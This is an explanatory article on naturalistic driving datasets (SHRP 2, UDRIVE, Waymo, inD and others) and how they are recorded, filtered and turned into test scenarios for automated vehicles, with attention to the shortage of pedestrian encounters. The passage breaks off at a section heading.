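# Naturalistic driving datasets for automated vehicles: uses, limits and the shortage of pedestrian encounters

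## What are naturalistic driving data, and what are they used for?

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of everyday road traffic in which nobody tells the drivers, cyclists or pedestrians what to do. Researchers make them with vehicle-mounted sensors, drones and roadside cameras. Road-safety researchers first collected them to learn why people crash. Engineers now also use them to build and test automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human, at Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International.

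### From a street crossing to a test

*Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (Chen, Zhao and Peng, 2017) reports 2,973 encounters at one crossing without traffic lights, near the campus transit centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In each, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of an approaching university bus. A Mobileye sensor on the bus logged the pedestrian's position relative to the bus, a GPS unit logged the bus's position, and the vehicle's electronics supplied its speed. The drivers were working their normal routes, and the pedestrians were on their way somewhere.

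To build a test, they first simplified each event. They treated the paths of the vehicle and pedestrian as straight lines at right angles and kept four quantities: the distance between the two along the road, the vehicle's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the time gap between one leaving the area where their paths cross and the other arriving there. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to all the events together. This is a probability distribution formed by adding overlapping bell curves, in this case ten. Given a distance, a vehicle speed and a time gap, the model produces a distribution of likely walking speeds.

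In the simulated test, a vehicle approaches at 5 metres per second, and when it is 30 metres away a pedestrian arrives at the roadside with a walking speed drawn from the model. Chen and colleagues ran each of 50 encounters twice with the same pedestrian, once using the driving strategy under test and once using a human strategy derived from the bus recordings. They compared how long each strategy took to get through and how safely it did so, because waiting far longer than a human would holds up traffic, while barely waiting endangers people.

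Unlike a real pedestrian, a simulated one keeps the walking speed it is given on arrival, so the test cannot show how the vehicle responds to someone who stops halfway or starts running. The data also come from only one crossing on one campus.

### How the recordings differ from other evidence

Driving data are usually called naturalistic when drivers get no special instructions, no experimenter is present, and the equipment is unobtrusive (Neale, Dingus and colleagues, *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*). In the 100-car study, the researchers hid radar antennas behind plastic number plates and a camera behind smoked plexiglass. The recordings contain severe fatigue, impairment and aggressive driving, which suggests that drivers quickly forgot about the equipment.

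Police compile crash records after the event and can miss contributing causes. In an example from Neale and colleagues, an officer records "following too close" as the cause of a rear-end collision, although the driver was also tired or distracted and traffic had backed up around a blind corner. Witnesses may be in shock, or may hide something out of embarrassment or fear of prosecution (Virginia Tech, 2005). Many collisions are never reported to the police. Only 12 of the 69 crashes that Neale and colleagues could analyse in full had a police report, though most of the other 57 were very minor, such as a tyre striking a kerb.

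Test tracks and driving simulators have a different weakness, because the experimenter decides what happens and the driver knows it is an experiment. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) argues that such controlled studies leave out the choices drivers make in the real world and the resulting risks. VTTI pioneered the naturalistic method, so it has some interest in the comparison, but Neale and colleagues also rightly call the older techniques valuable. On a track, an experimenter can repeat a crossing twenty times and change one thing each time, whereas naturalistic recordings capture each event only once and include few dangerous ones.

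Researchers can combine naturalistic driving data with other sources. Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) combined ten years of US national crash data with data from more than 34 million miles of naturalistic driving, because the datasets differ in how severe, detailed and representative their cases are. They used the combined data to generate test cases for vehicle systems, starting with turns at intersections.

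### From studying drivers to testing machines

Twenty years earlier, researchers used naturalistic driving data to study drivers, not to produce test cases for automated vehicles. Before 2005 VTTI had used the method on truck drivers, mostly to study fatigue. For its 100-Car Study, it then put instruments in 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year each, to find out what drivers do just before a crash. Some form of inattention to the road ahead contributed to 78 per cent of the crashes and 65 per cent of the near-crashes, meaning events that needed a rapid, severe evasive manoeuvre to avoid a collision. None of the 69 crashes and only 6 of the 761 near-crashes involved a pedestrian.

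A much larger successor, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded more than 3,000 volunteer drivers in six US states. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *Overview* lists about 35 million vehicle miles, 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Like its predecessor, SHRP 2 studied how driver behaviour affects crash risk, so its cameras filmed the driver's face and hands as well as the road.

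ADS developers need to know where each car, cyclist and pedestrian around the vehicle is from moment to moment, how fast they move and how they respond to one another, rather than what a driver's face shows. The Ann Arbor bus recordings are of this newer kind, as are drone films of intersections, which capture every road user in view from above.

### One crossing at three levels

In the testing literature, the ego vehicle is the one from whose viewpoint a scene is described. In a test, it is the vehicle under test. The challenger is the other road user whose path comes close to it. In Ann Arbor, the bus was the ego vehicle and the pedestrian was the challenger. A scenario is a stretch of traffic over time, including the road, the road users and their movements. Engineers call it an ego-to-pedestrian scenario when the nearest challenger is a pedestrian.

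The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the range of roads, weather, speeds and traffic it is designed to handle. For example, one system's ODD might be city streets with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. Heavy snow at night would then be outside the ODD, so nobody would need to show that the system can drive in those conditions.

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes describing scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range, optionally with a probability distribution or correlations between quantities. A concrete scenario gives each quantity one value, and is the only kind that can be used directly in a test.

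The zebra crossing below follows an example in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) and uses its concrete values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Level | The same pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian walks over a zebra crossing as the ego vehicle approaches. |
| Logical | The ego vehicle drives at 5 to 14 m/s. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 to 2 m/s and sets off when the vehicle is 1.5 to 4 seconds away. |
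| Concrete | The ego vehicle drives at 8 m/s. The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s and sets off when the vehicle is 2.5 seconds away. |

Terms vary between authors. The ontology paper uses "scenario" only for the version with numbers and calls the version in words a "scenario category". The functional, logical and concrete levels are still widely used. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) lists highway safety assurance and the clustering of real-world scenarios among the uses of logical scenarios.

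Menzel and colleagues intended designers to describe a scenario in words, then set ranges for its parameters, then choose exact values. Analysts of recorded driving work in the opposite direction, because every recorded event already has exact values. They assign each of these concrete scenarios to an existing logical scenario or, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) allows, to a new one. They can then base the ranges on what people did. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by contrast, the researchers set the ranges themselves for a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. The pedestrian's starting delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 7 and 15 seconds. This works well for finding failures but doesn't show how often such a pedestrian turns up.

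Testers make two changes to turn a concrete scenario into a test. First, they remove the ego vehicle's own behaviour. In the real-world version of the zebra crossing, the driver brakes, stops 4 metres short, waits 3 seconds and moves off, but in the test version the vehicle gets only a starting speed and a destination, because the test examines its response. Second, they add pass/fail criteria, which distinguish a test case from a scenario in the definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448.

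The choice of criteria can decide whether a vehicle passes a test. At a steady 8 metres per second, the vehicle in the table reaches the crossing 2.5 seconds after the pedestrian sets off. In the ontology paper's layout, the pedestrian starts 4.5 metres from the middle of the vehicle's path and takes 4.5 seconds to get there. A vehicle that never braked would go through the crossing about two seconds ahead of a pedestrian who had priority, and a tester who counted only collisions would record a pass.

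### Why mileage alone was not enough

For driver assistance, where a human remains responsible, manufacturers could show safety by driving many test kilometres on proving grounds and public roads. Menzel and colleagues judged this economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation. *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2022) puts the requirement at billions of representative kilometres before launch. The distance is so large because crashes are rare. Human drivers in Michigan have about three per million miles, so nearly all test driving passes without the events that would distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.

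Scenario-based testing targets those events. Testers pick the scenarios that matter, vary them, and run most of them in simulation and a smaller number on test tracks and public roads. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a "Driver Licensing Test" of this kind from 14 scenarios. For a cut-in, where another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, they extracted 11,701 real examples from a driving dataset, calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake in each possible version, and graded the difficulty by the share of recorded drivers who had braked that hard. A mid-risk case requires braking that only 1 to 10 per cent of those drivers reached. They ran every case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

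Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in simulation. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk, but failed 26 of 33 cases with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. In one failure, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away, which they considered low-risk, but the software braked late and weakly. A developer can act on this kind of result much more easily than on a crash rate. On a test track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 stopped for a child dummy in all five pedestrian cases they tried, too few to say much about its reliability.

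Scenario testing does not produce a crash rate directly, as driving on public roads does, because the tester chooses which situations arise and how often. To derive a rate from the results, the tester needs to know the frequency of each scenario in real traffic and whether the set leaves any out. Liu and colleagues' 14 scenarios match 71.5 per cent of the crash types in their urban ODD, and the team added a separate test in simulated traffic to estimate the crash rate. Naturalistic data appeal to ADS developers largely because they are the obvious place to look for scenario frequencies.

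In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing and to document a safety case, a structured argument that the system can drive safely. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

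### What developers do with the data

Developers use recorded traffic to train the ADS itself as well as to derive tests. Software that predicts where other road users will go learns by receiving the start of a recorded movement and predicting the rest. Liu and colleagues took their cut-ins from the Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting Dataset, which was made for training such software. Reusing recordings this way saves a great deal of data collection, but a company that trains and tests on the same recordings risks evaluating its software on examples it has already learned.

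A simulator also needs other road users who behave believably. Chen and colleagues fitted their pedestrians directly to recorded crossings. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), the simulated pedestrian instead learns to cross by reinforcement learning (trial and error), under limits on what a person can perceive, how often they can decide and how they can move. Its behaviour matches ten crossing phenomena documented in earlier research. Even a model built this way has to be checked against observations of real people.

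Recordings are attractive for deriving test scenarios because they contain events that experts would not think to write down. Weber and colleagues found illegal U-turns at the German intersection they studied. They wanted a method that could discover such scenario types in the data instead of sorting every event into predefined categories.

The recordings also provide a human benchmark, as in Chen and colleagues' paired runs and Liu and colleagues' braking percentiles. The benchmark's usefulness depends on who drove. The 100-Car Study recruited many drivers under 25 and people who drove more than average to record more crashes, so a comparison with those drivers would make an ADS look better than a comparison with typical drivers would.

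Weber and colleagues had 369 ego-to-vehicle scenarios to classify from Bendplatz, an intersection in Aachen, but only 33 ego-to-pedestrian scenarios. An automated driving system must be most careful around pedestrians, yet ordinary traffic recordings contain few usable examples of encounters with them.

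## How are the data recorded, and what does each method miss?

Part of the shortage of pedestrian encounters comes from how the data are collected. Researchers mainly record everyday traffic by putting instruments in volunteers' own cars, saving sensor data from a developer's test fleet, or filming one place from above with a drone or fixed camera. A volunteer's car provides months of data on one person's driving but little about anyone outside it. A drone captures every pedestrian at an intersection, but only for about twenty minutes at a time and in good weather.

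### Volunteers' own cars

For SHRP 2, technicians fitted each volunteer's car with accelerometers, a forward radar and four cameras, two facing the driver and two facing the road ahead and behind. They also connected the equipment to the car's own network to log speed, braking and accelerator use. The study ran from 2010 to 2013, and Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo each supplied more than a fifth of the data, according to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016).

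Recording usually began about 30 seconds after the driver switched on the ignition, so the first moments of a trip, often in a driveway or car park, are missing. The 3,358 vehicles produced 6,559,367 files, of which the team kept 5,512,900. Most of the rest had an unidentified driver, probably a relative or friend who had borrowed the car without signing a consent form. Staff had to look at nearly every file to find these trips, which occurred in all but nine vehicles.

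The equipment records what the volunteer did in the seconds before a crash, but Hankey and colleagues warn that researchers usually learn very little about the other people involved. The forward camera films a pedestrian who steps into the road, but video alone does not give the distance and walking speed needed for a test scenario.

The European study UDRIVE partly fixed this. Between October 2015 and May 2017 it recorded car drivers in five countries, truck drivers in the Netherlands and motor-scooter riders in Spain. The cars' Mobileye sensors, the same make as on the Ann Arbor buses, continuously measured the distance to pedestrians and other objects. From this the system calculated time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. By April 2017 the database held 42,724 hours from cars and 41,397 from trucks (Jansen, Lotan and colleagues,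 2017, *Interactions with vulnerable road users*).

A third study used much cheaper equipment. In March 2012 researchers in Indianapolis began a year of recording with 110 cars, each with an ordinary dashboard camera stuck to the windscreen. The camera also logged position once a second and acceleration ten times a second. Drivers posted the memory cards back or dropped them off. Du, Yang and colleagues report in *Pedestrian Behavior Analysis Using 110-Car Naturalistic Driving Data in USA* that cards disappeared in the post and cameras broke, fell off or shifted their angle.

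To study pedestrians, the Indianapolis team first had to find them in the video. Detection software searched about 15,000 hours of it, or 1.7 billion frames, and picked out about 2 million frames that might show a pedestrian. Trained reviewers then removed false detections and repeats, leaving 9,097 short videos. This saved the reviewers from watching all the footage, but they saw only what the software had selected, so they couldn't catch pedestrians it missed.

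All of these studies depend on who agrees to take part. In Indianapolis, 865 people answered the advertisements, 350 were eligible, and the team chose 116 whose age, sex, ethnicity and home area roughly matched the region. The team also had to exclude cars whose cigarette lighter socket stayed live with the engine off, because the camera drew its power from that socket. Matching participants to the region corrects for age or neighbourhood but not for willingness to be filmed, and people who often drive drunk may well be less willing than most.

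Researchers who record professional fleets don't have to advertise for volunteers, but the drivers they record are an unusual group. Pereira and Prevedouros (2021) used 233 taxi vans on Oahu, Hawaii, in *Naturalistic Driving Database Development and Analysis of Crash and Near-Crash Traffic Events*. They recommend studying non-professional drivers next because those drivers make up most of the traffic.

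Car manufacturers can also collect data from their customers' cars, since many new cars already transmit it. Han, Karbowski and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data*, analysed more than a million kilometres from 1,875 Hyundai cars whose owners used the company's connected service. They argue that such data show typical drivers on their daily trips, whereas drivers in pilot studies know they are being recorded and follow specified routes. But the data contain only one reading per second and nothing to explain why a car slowed down. The analysts had to infer a cut-in from a sudden drop in the distance to the vehicle ahead, for example from 60 metres to 20 within a second. An encounter with a pedestrian would appear only as unexplained braking.

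### Finding the crashes in five million trips

Nobody can watch several years of video from thousands of cars, so analysts use rules, called triggers, that flag moments when a sensor reading passes a threshold. They then check those moments on video.

The SHRP 2 team used a dozen triggers. One flagged braking of at least 0.65 g (0.65 times the acceleration due to gravity, or about 6.4 metres per second squared). Another flagged sideways acceleration of at least 0.75 g lasting 0.2 seconds. On freeways, where hard braking is less common, the braking threshold was 0.3 g. Other triggers detected swerves or the anti-lock brakes activating, and drivers could also press a button to report an incident.

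Most alarms were false. Reviewers confirmed a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict in 22 per cent of the hard-braking alarms, 8 per cent of the freeway alarms and 4 per cent of the anti-lock brake alarms. They confirmed 15 per cent of drivers' button presses, a higher rate than for most of the automatic rules, although drivers sometimes pressed the button for incidents that involved other vehicles. The reviewers looked at parts of about 6.7 per cent of all trip files.

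They confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. (The study's public website shows 1,541 crashes because it leaves out some rollovers.) The crashes include 637 cases in which a tyre struck something, typically a kerb, at little risk to anyone. Hankey and colleagues estimate that only 271 crashes were serious enough to report to the police.

Staff then coded 75 details of each event, from the weather to what the driver's hands were doing. In tests they matched an expert's answers 88 per cent of the time for crashes and near-crashes. They did worst on traffic density, at 63 per cent, mainly because they picked a neighbouring category. A researcher should therefore merge neighbouring density categories before relying on them.

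The team also drew 32,586 random samples of ordinary driving, known as baselines, and balanced 20,000 of them so that each driver appeared in proportion to time at the wheel. Baselines are useful because crash recordings alone can mislead. For example, drivers check their mirrors often, so mirror checks occur before many crashes, and only a comparison with ordinary driving shows that they are common there too.

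Triggers miss events as well as raising false alarms. The SHRP 2 reviewers started with the most violent alarms, and Hankey and colleagues expect that many more near-crashes than crashes remain undetected. In their example, another car almost hits the side of the volunteer's vehicle, but the other driver does all the braking, so the volunteer's car moves normally and no threshold is crossed.

Triggers also miss the event when a pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb. Jansen and colleagues make this point about UDRIVE's scooters, where triggers cannot find a conflict that only the other road user reacted to. Triggers can also flag mostly irrelevant events. In 497 hours of scooter riding, the acceleration rules flagged almost 1,300 events. The researchers could check about 500 of these on video, and two were relevant to safety. Nearly all the others were speed bumps, tight bends, parking manoeuvres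 and ordinary stops.

To find conflicts between cars and pedestrians, the UDRIVE team used collision warnings from the Mobileye system, which were hidden from the drivers. The warnings depend on the pedestrian's position and the car's approach speed, so they can flag a conflict even when the driver does nothing. The team identified just over 400 conflicts this way. But in the group with the fastest cars, the pedestrian was mostly still on the pavement and may not have intended to cross. The warnings therefore catch cases that a braking rule would miss, but someone still has to watch the video to decide which were dangerous.

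### Development fleets

Companies that build automated driving systems run cars with cameras on all sides and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors locate road users around the car several times a second, providing data much closer to what a test scenario needs.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, contains 574 hours of traffic recorded in six US cities and divided into 104,000 clips of 20 seconds. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how software turned the raw recordings into tracks. A detector first draws a three-dimensional box around each object in every lidar frame, and a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. A third program then uses the whole track to correct the position and size of its boxes.

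Waymo did this work on large computers after the drive, so the software could use later frames to interpret earlier ones, which a car cannot do while driving. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most other datasets of this type supply the output of the car's own real-time software, including its errors.

Those errors can be large. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, compared three fleet datasets with DeepUrban, a set of drone recordings. In the data from Lyft's former self-driving unit, they found vehicles apparently moving at almost 360 kilometres per hour and others facing the wrong way. Recorded acceleration or braking exceeded 6 metres per second squared for nearly 10 per cent of road users in the Lyft data and nearly 12 per cent in Argoverse 2, the dataset from which Liu and colleagues took their cut-ins.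 The figure was about 1 per cent in nuPlan, another fleet dataset, and zero in DeepUrban.

City drivers do not brake or accelerate that hard 10% of the time, so most of these readings must be measurement errors. The limit is also close to SHRP 2's hard-braking trigger. Running that trigger on the Lyft or Argoverse 2 tracks without cleaning them would flag thousands of false emergencies.

A car's sensors also have a limited range and cannot detect a person behind a parked van. Ettinger and colleagues mark every moment at which an object's position is missing for such reasons. If a pedestrian walks out from behind the van, the track starts when the person appears and omits their approach to the kerb. The track is a reasonable record of what the car could have detected, but it gives little information about how the pedestrian came to cross there.

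Notz, Becker and colleagues (2020) argue in *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* that trained drivers drive test cars cautiously, which changes how surrounding drivers behave, especially at motorway merges. They add that most datasets recorded from test cars contain only a few trajectories for any one location. Lyft's dataset is an exception, with 1,118 hours recorded on about 10 kilometres of road, but it covers very few places.

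Companies choose which clips to publish, and this is the most serious limit for anyone who wants frequencies. Ettinger and colleagues searched a Waymo collection orders of magnitude larger than the published one for merges, unprotected turns, close passes, high accelerations and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. They did this because most driving is straight and at constant speed, and prediction software learns little from it. As a result, 57 per cent of the published clips contain a pedestrian, but that percentage reflects the search and cannot be used as the share of all recorded traffic that involves pedestrians.

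Short clips can also miss part of an encounter. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each, according to *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). That is long enough for a cut-in, but a pedestrian who waits at the kerb, starts, hesitates and then crosses may need longer.

### Drones and fixed cameras

Filming from above removes most of the occlusion and uses no test car. The best-known urban example is inD, from RWTH Aachen University. It contains more than 11,500 road users, over 5,000 of them pedestrians and cyclists, at four intersections in Aachen. The 33 pedestrian scenarios come from one of these intersections, Bendplatz.

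For *The inD Dataset*, Bock, Krajewski and colleagues (2019) filmed from a drone hovering at up to 100 metres, which covered an area of at most 140 by 70 metres. Software corrected the lens distortion and aligned every frame with the first, because even a stabilised drone drifts. The researchers outlined road users by hand in 400 images and used these to train two neural networks, one for small objects and one for large, to mark which pixels belonged to a road user. Further steps sorted the results into pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks and buses, joined them into tracks and smoothed the tracks.

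At this height one pixel covers about 4 by 4 centimetres, so a person standing still covers roughly 10 by 10 pixels. This is enough to locate someone well, but not to show where they are looking. The smoothing step assumes constant acceleration and fills short gaps, for example when a traffic sign hides someone. This works for someone walking steadily, but it may blur the moment when a pedestrian stops suddenly, which testers care about.

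A drone at 100 metres normally goes unnoticed, so people behave as usual, which is an advantage over a conspicuous test car. But a flight gave only 20 to 22 minutes of video, and the whole dataset contains 10 hours, collected between 2017 and 2019. The team flew only in good light and low wind to get sharp, steady images, so the recordings contain no traffic at night, when pedestrians are harder for drivers to see.

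The choice of site matters even more. Weber and colleagues list the number of pedestrians and cyclists per vehicle at each inD intersection. The ratio is 1.6 at Frankenburg, beside a park and a zebra crossing; 0.5 at Bendplatz, near the university; and 0.07 at the suburban T-junction at Heckstrasse. All four inD intersections are in one city and have the same speed limit, yet the ratio differs more than twentyfold. An average over the four therefore mostly reflects which sites the researchers picked.

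All of the inD sites also lack traffic lights. *SIND* (2022) covers a signalised intersection in China and matches the drone video with the state of the lights. Without that match, an analyst cannot tell a pedestrian who crossed on red from one who had priority.

The same university's earlier highD dataset covers six sites on German motorways, with 110,500 vehicles and no pedestrians. The Silicon Valley Intersections dataset, which Weber and colleagues used alongside inD, covers seven sites in California. One, in San José, is next to a highway entrance and has only vehicles.

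Cameras on buildings or poles can run for much longer than a drone, but the vehicle tracks taken from their footage can be wrong or incomplete. The US government's NGSIM project filmed highways and city streets in 2005 and 2006, mostly from tall buildings, and its data became a standard source for traffic research. *The highD Dataset* (2018) lists the defects that later work found in the raw NGSIM tracks, including collisions that never took place and physically impossible speeds. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which covers four miles of an American interstate from poles, reports tracks that break off because the software lost a vehicle or because a crash had damaged the equipment on one pole.

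Fixed cameras can record for longer, but some datasets made with them are still short. A US government dataset listed by Open Net Zero covers four neighbouring intersections from 3 to 5 p.m. on one sunny weekday. *The IMPTC Dataset* (2023) is more useful for this topic because it uses sensors mounted at an intersection to follow pedestrians and cyclists in particular. Ko-PER, an older dataset from a similar research intersection, has 340 trajectories from less than an hour of recording.

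### What the releases of 2025 and 2026 add

The newest fleet datasets are larger and cover many more places than earlier ones, which came from a handful of cities. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that it would publish 20-second driving clips from more than 1,000 cities in the United States and Europe. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026) gives the size as 1,727 hours from 25 countries. Every clip has camera and lidar recordings, and about half also have radar, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which uses the data for training. The wider coverage is a big improvement for developers whose vehicles must cope with unfamiliar road layouts.

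*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a private NVIDIA collection of about 3.1 million 20-second clips, some 17,000 hours in total, or ten times the public release. NVIDIA selected these clips to match a target mix of driving conditions, so even this collection would not show directly how often events happen on the road.

Waymo took the opposite course and published a small set of difficult cases. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, present 4,021 clips sorted into 11 groups, among them construction zones, debris, cyclists and pedestrians. The pedestrian group includes people who were hard to see because of the weather or an obstacle, and people who did something unexpected. (They put the total at about 12 hours, although 4,021 clips of 20 seconds would last 22.)

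Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs to show how rare unusual situations are. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept roughly a third of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. That final figure is the share of driving that met Waymo's criteria and satisfied its reviewers, for all groups together, rather than the frequency of dangerous situations. Looser rules would have given a higher number. The dataset is valuable for testing whether software copes with unusual situations, but nearly useless for estimating how often they occur.

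The clips also come from a mixture of automated and manual driving, so a human benchmark built from them could include driving by software. *PAVE* (2025) labels each segment as human or automated driving, and offers over 140 hours of data from production cars, including a Tesla Model Y and a NIO ET7.

Dashcams are also coming back into use. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses footage that the company NATIX collected in 28 countries between June and December 2025, in videos about a minute long. *CROWD* (2026) presents continuous dashcam recordings of city driving from around the world, which avoids cutting encounters short. Both share a weakness with SHRP 2's forward camera, because someone must still estimate where each pedestrian was.

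Drone datasets are no longer small, at least for vehicles. *FLUID* (2025) provides trajectories from urban intersections with traffic lights, where earlier sets with comparable detail typically covered three or four sites. *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) adds more urban recordings and describes another large collection, from Songdo in South Korea, with about a million vehicle trajectories from 20 intersections.

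The table lists the main datasets. Published totals do not always agree. Kurenkov and colleagues report 1,500 hours for nuPlan, while *ReDrive* (2026) reports about 1,200. *DRIFT open dataset* lists more than 13,500 trajectories for inD, while Bock and colleagues announced 11,500.

| Dataset | Size | Place and period | Roads | Road users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 | 3,358 vehicles; 5,512,900 trip files | Six US sites, 2010–2013 | Wherever volunteers drove | The volunteer in detail; others on video | Hankey and colleagues |
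| UDRIVE | 186 car drivers, 42,724 h; 48 truck drivers, 41,397 h; 47 scooter riders, 859 h | Six European countries, 2015–2017 | Wherever participants drove | Drivers and riders; pedestrians and cyclists near them | Jansen and colleagues |
| Indianapolis 110-car study | About 1.1 million miles | Greater Indianapolis, one year from March 2012 | Urban, suburban, rural, highway | Pedestrians, from forward video | Du and colleagues |
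| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 574 h in 20 s clips | Six US cities, released 2021 | 1,750 km of roads | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Ettinger and colleagues |
| nuPlan | About 1,200 h, 120 h of it with full sensor data | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore; released 2021 | City roads | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | *ReDrive* |
| Argoverse 2 | 763 h in 11 s clips | Six cities, released 2023 | City roads | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Kurenkov and colleagues |
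| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 h in 20 s clips | 25 countries, released 2025 | Varied | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | NVIDIA |
| Waymo end-to-end set | 4,021 clips | Unnamed cities, released 2025 | Local roads, larger city roads, freeways | All types, plus animals and debris | Xu and colleagues |
| highD | 110,500 vehicles; 16 h | Six German sites, released 2018 | Motorways | Vehicles only | Bock and colleagues |
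| inD | More than 11,500 road users; 10 h | Four sites in Aachen, 2017–2019 | Intersections without lights | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Bock and colleagues |
| Silicon Valley Intersections | Seven sites | California, released 2020 | Intersections, one by a highway entrance | Varies by site; one has vehicles only | Weber and colleagues |

### Who may use the recordings

Video of a driver's face and records of where someone's car goes every morning are personal data. The SHRP 2 team had its coders work in locked rooms without phones, on computers without internet access. Its public website leaves out everything that could identify a participant, and the only video it shows of each event is from the forward camera. More than 1,000 researchers had registered by 2016, which suggests that much of the data is still useful within these limits.

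Hyundai's customer data are much harder to access. The company rounded each car's location until only the US state was recognisable, so nobody can link a braking event to a particular crossing. Han and colleagues had to process the trips on a server that Hyundai controlled. They publish statistics but no individual trajectories, so other researchers cannot check the results.

Protecting the privacy of people outside the car also removes information from the data. NATIX blurs faces and number plates, which removes any sign of whether a pedestrian had noticed the car. Waymo hides the names of the cities in its end-to-end dataset, so users cannot compare the clips with local crash records. By August 2026, NATIX had made only 100 of its 5,500 hours public, though it plans to release more than 2,000.

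Licences restrict use even where privacy is not the issue. Bock and colleagues offer inD for non-commercial research, so a manufacturer cannot simply download it to support a safety case. NVIDIA describes its dataset as open to commercial and non-commercial research, but the licence for a related release, NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, allows only internal development of driving systems that use NVIDIA technology, and NVIDIA can revoke it. Before relying on such data as safety evidence, a developer should settle whether it may show the data to a regulator and what happens to the evidence if the licence ends.

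## How is a test scenario built from a recording?

A tracked recording does not mark where scenarios begin and end, or which ones matter for safety. Engineers usually pick scenarios out with hand-written rules, and *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) still describes this stage as heavily rule-based.

### Tagging the tracks

Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2023) applied such rules to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset*. They first repaired the tracks by filling any gap in a road user's recorded positions with a straight line. They also smoothed each road user's speed, assuming that sudden jumps were measurement errors.

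Next, software attached tags to every road user at every time step. Some tags describe the road user's own motion, such as "standing still", which applies if it moves less than 1 per cent of its own length between two readings. At ten readings a second, the threshold is 0.45 metres per second for a car 4.5 metres long and 0.05 metres per second for a pedestrian who takes up half a metre. The pedestrian threshold is so low that noise in the track may exceed it.

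Turns need a more careful rule, because one that requires the heading to change faster than a fixed rate for a fixed time misses both very quick and very slow turns. Guo and colleagues' software starts measuring when the heading changes by more than about 5 degrees per second and stops when the rate falls below that. It records a turn only if the heading has changed by more than 45 degrees in total.

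Other tags relate a road user to the map. The software measures how much of a pedestrian's outline overlaps a crosswalk, and tags the pedestrian as entering if the overlap is growing, staying if it is steady and leaving if it is shrinking. If there is no overlap yet, it projects the pedestrian's motion three seconds ahead and tags them as approaching if the projected path touches the crosswalk.

The last group relates road users to one another. Two road users are in "close proximity" if their outlines would overlap when each is doubled in length and width. They have an "estimated collision" if they would overlap within the next five seconds, assuming both keep their present speed and rate of turn.

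A scenario type is then a combination of tags. The tags for a vehicle passing a cyclist, for example, must show that both are moving straight ahead in the same direction and close together, with the cyclist to the vehicle's left or right. The software tags each recording once and reuses the tags for every scenario type, which keeps the search fast. Guo and colleagues took this idea from *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) and extended it from motorways to city streets.

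Their pedestrian type requires a pedestrian to be crossing a vehicle's lane while the two are on a collision course. This rule picks out drivers who give way normally as well as near misses. In the earlier zebra crossing example, a car doing 8 metres per second is 20 metres away when a pedestrian sets off at 1 metre per second. At first there is no estimated collision, because the car would pass well ahead of the pedestrian. The driver brakes evenly to stop 4 metres short. After 2.5 seconds the car has about 6 metres left at 3 metres per second and the pedestrian has 2 metres left, so both are about two seconds from the same spot and the tag appears.

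### What the rules found

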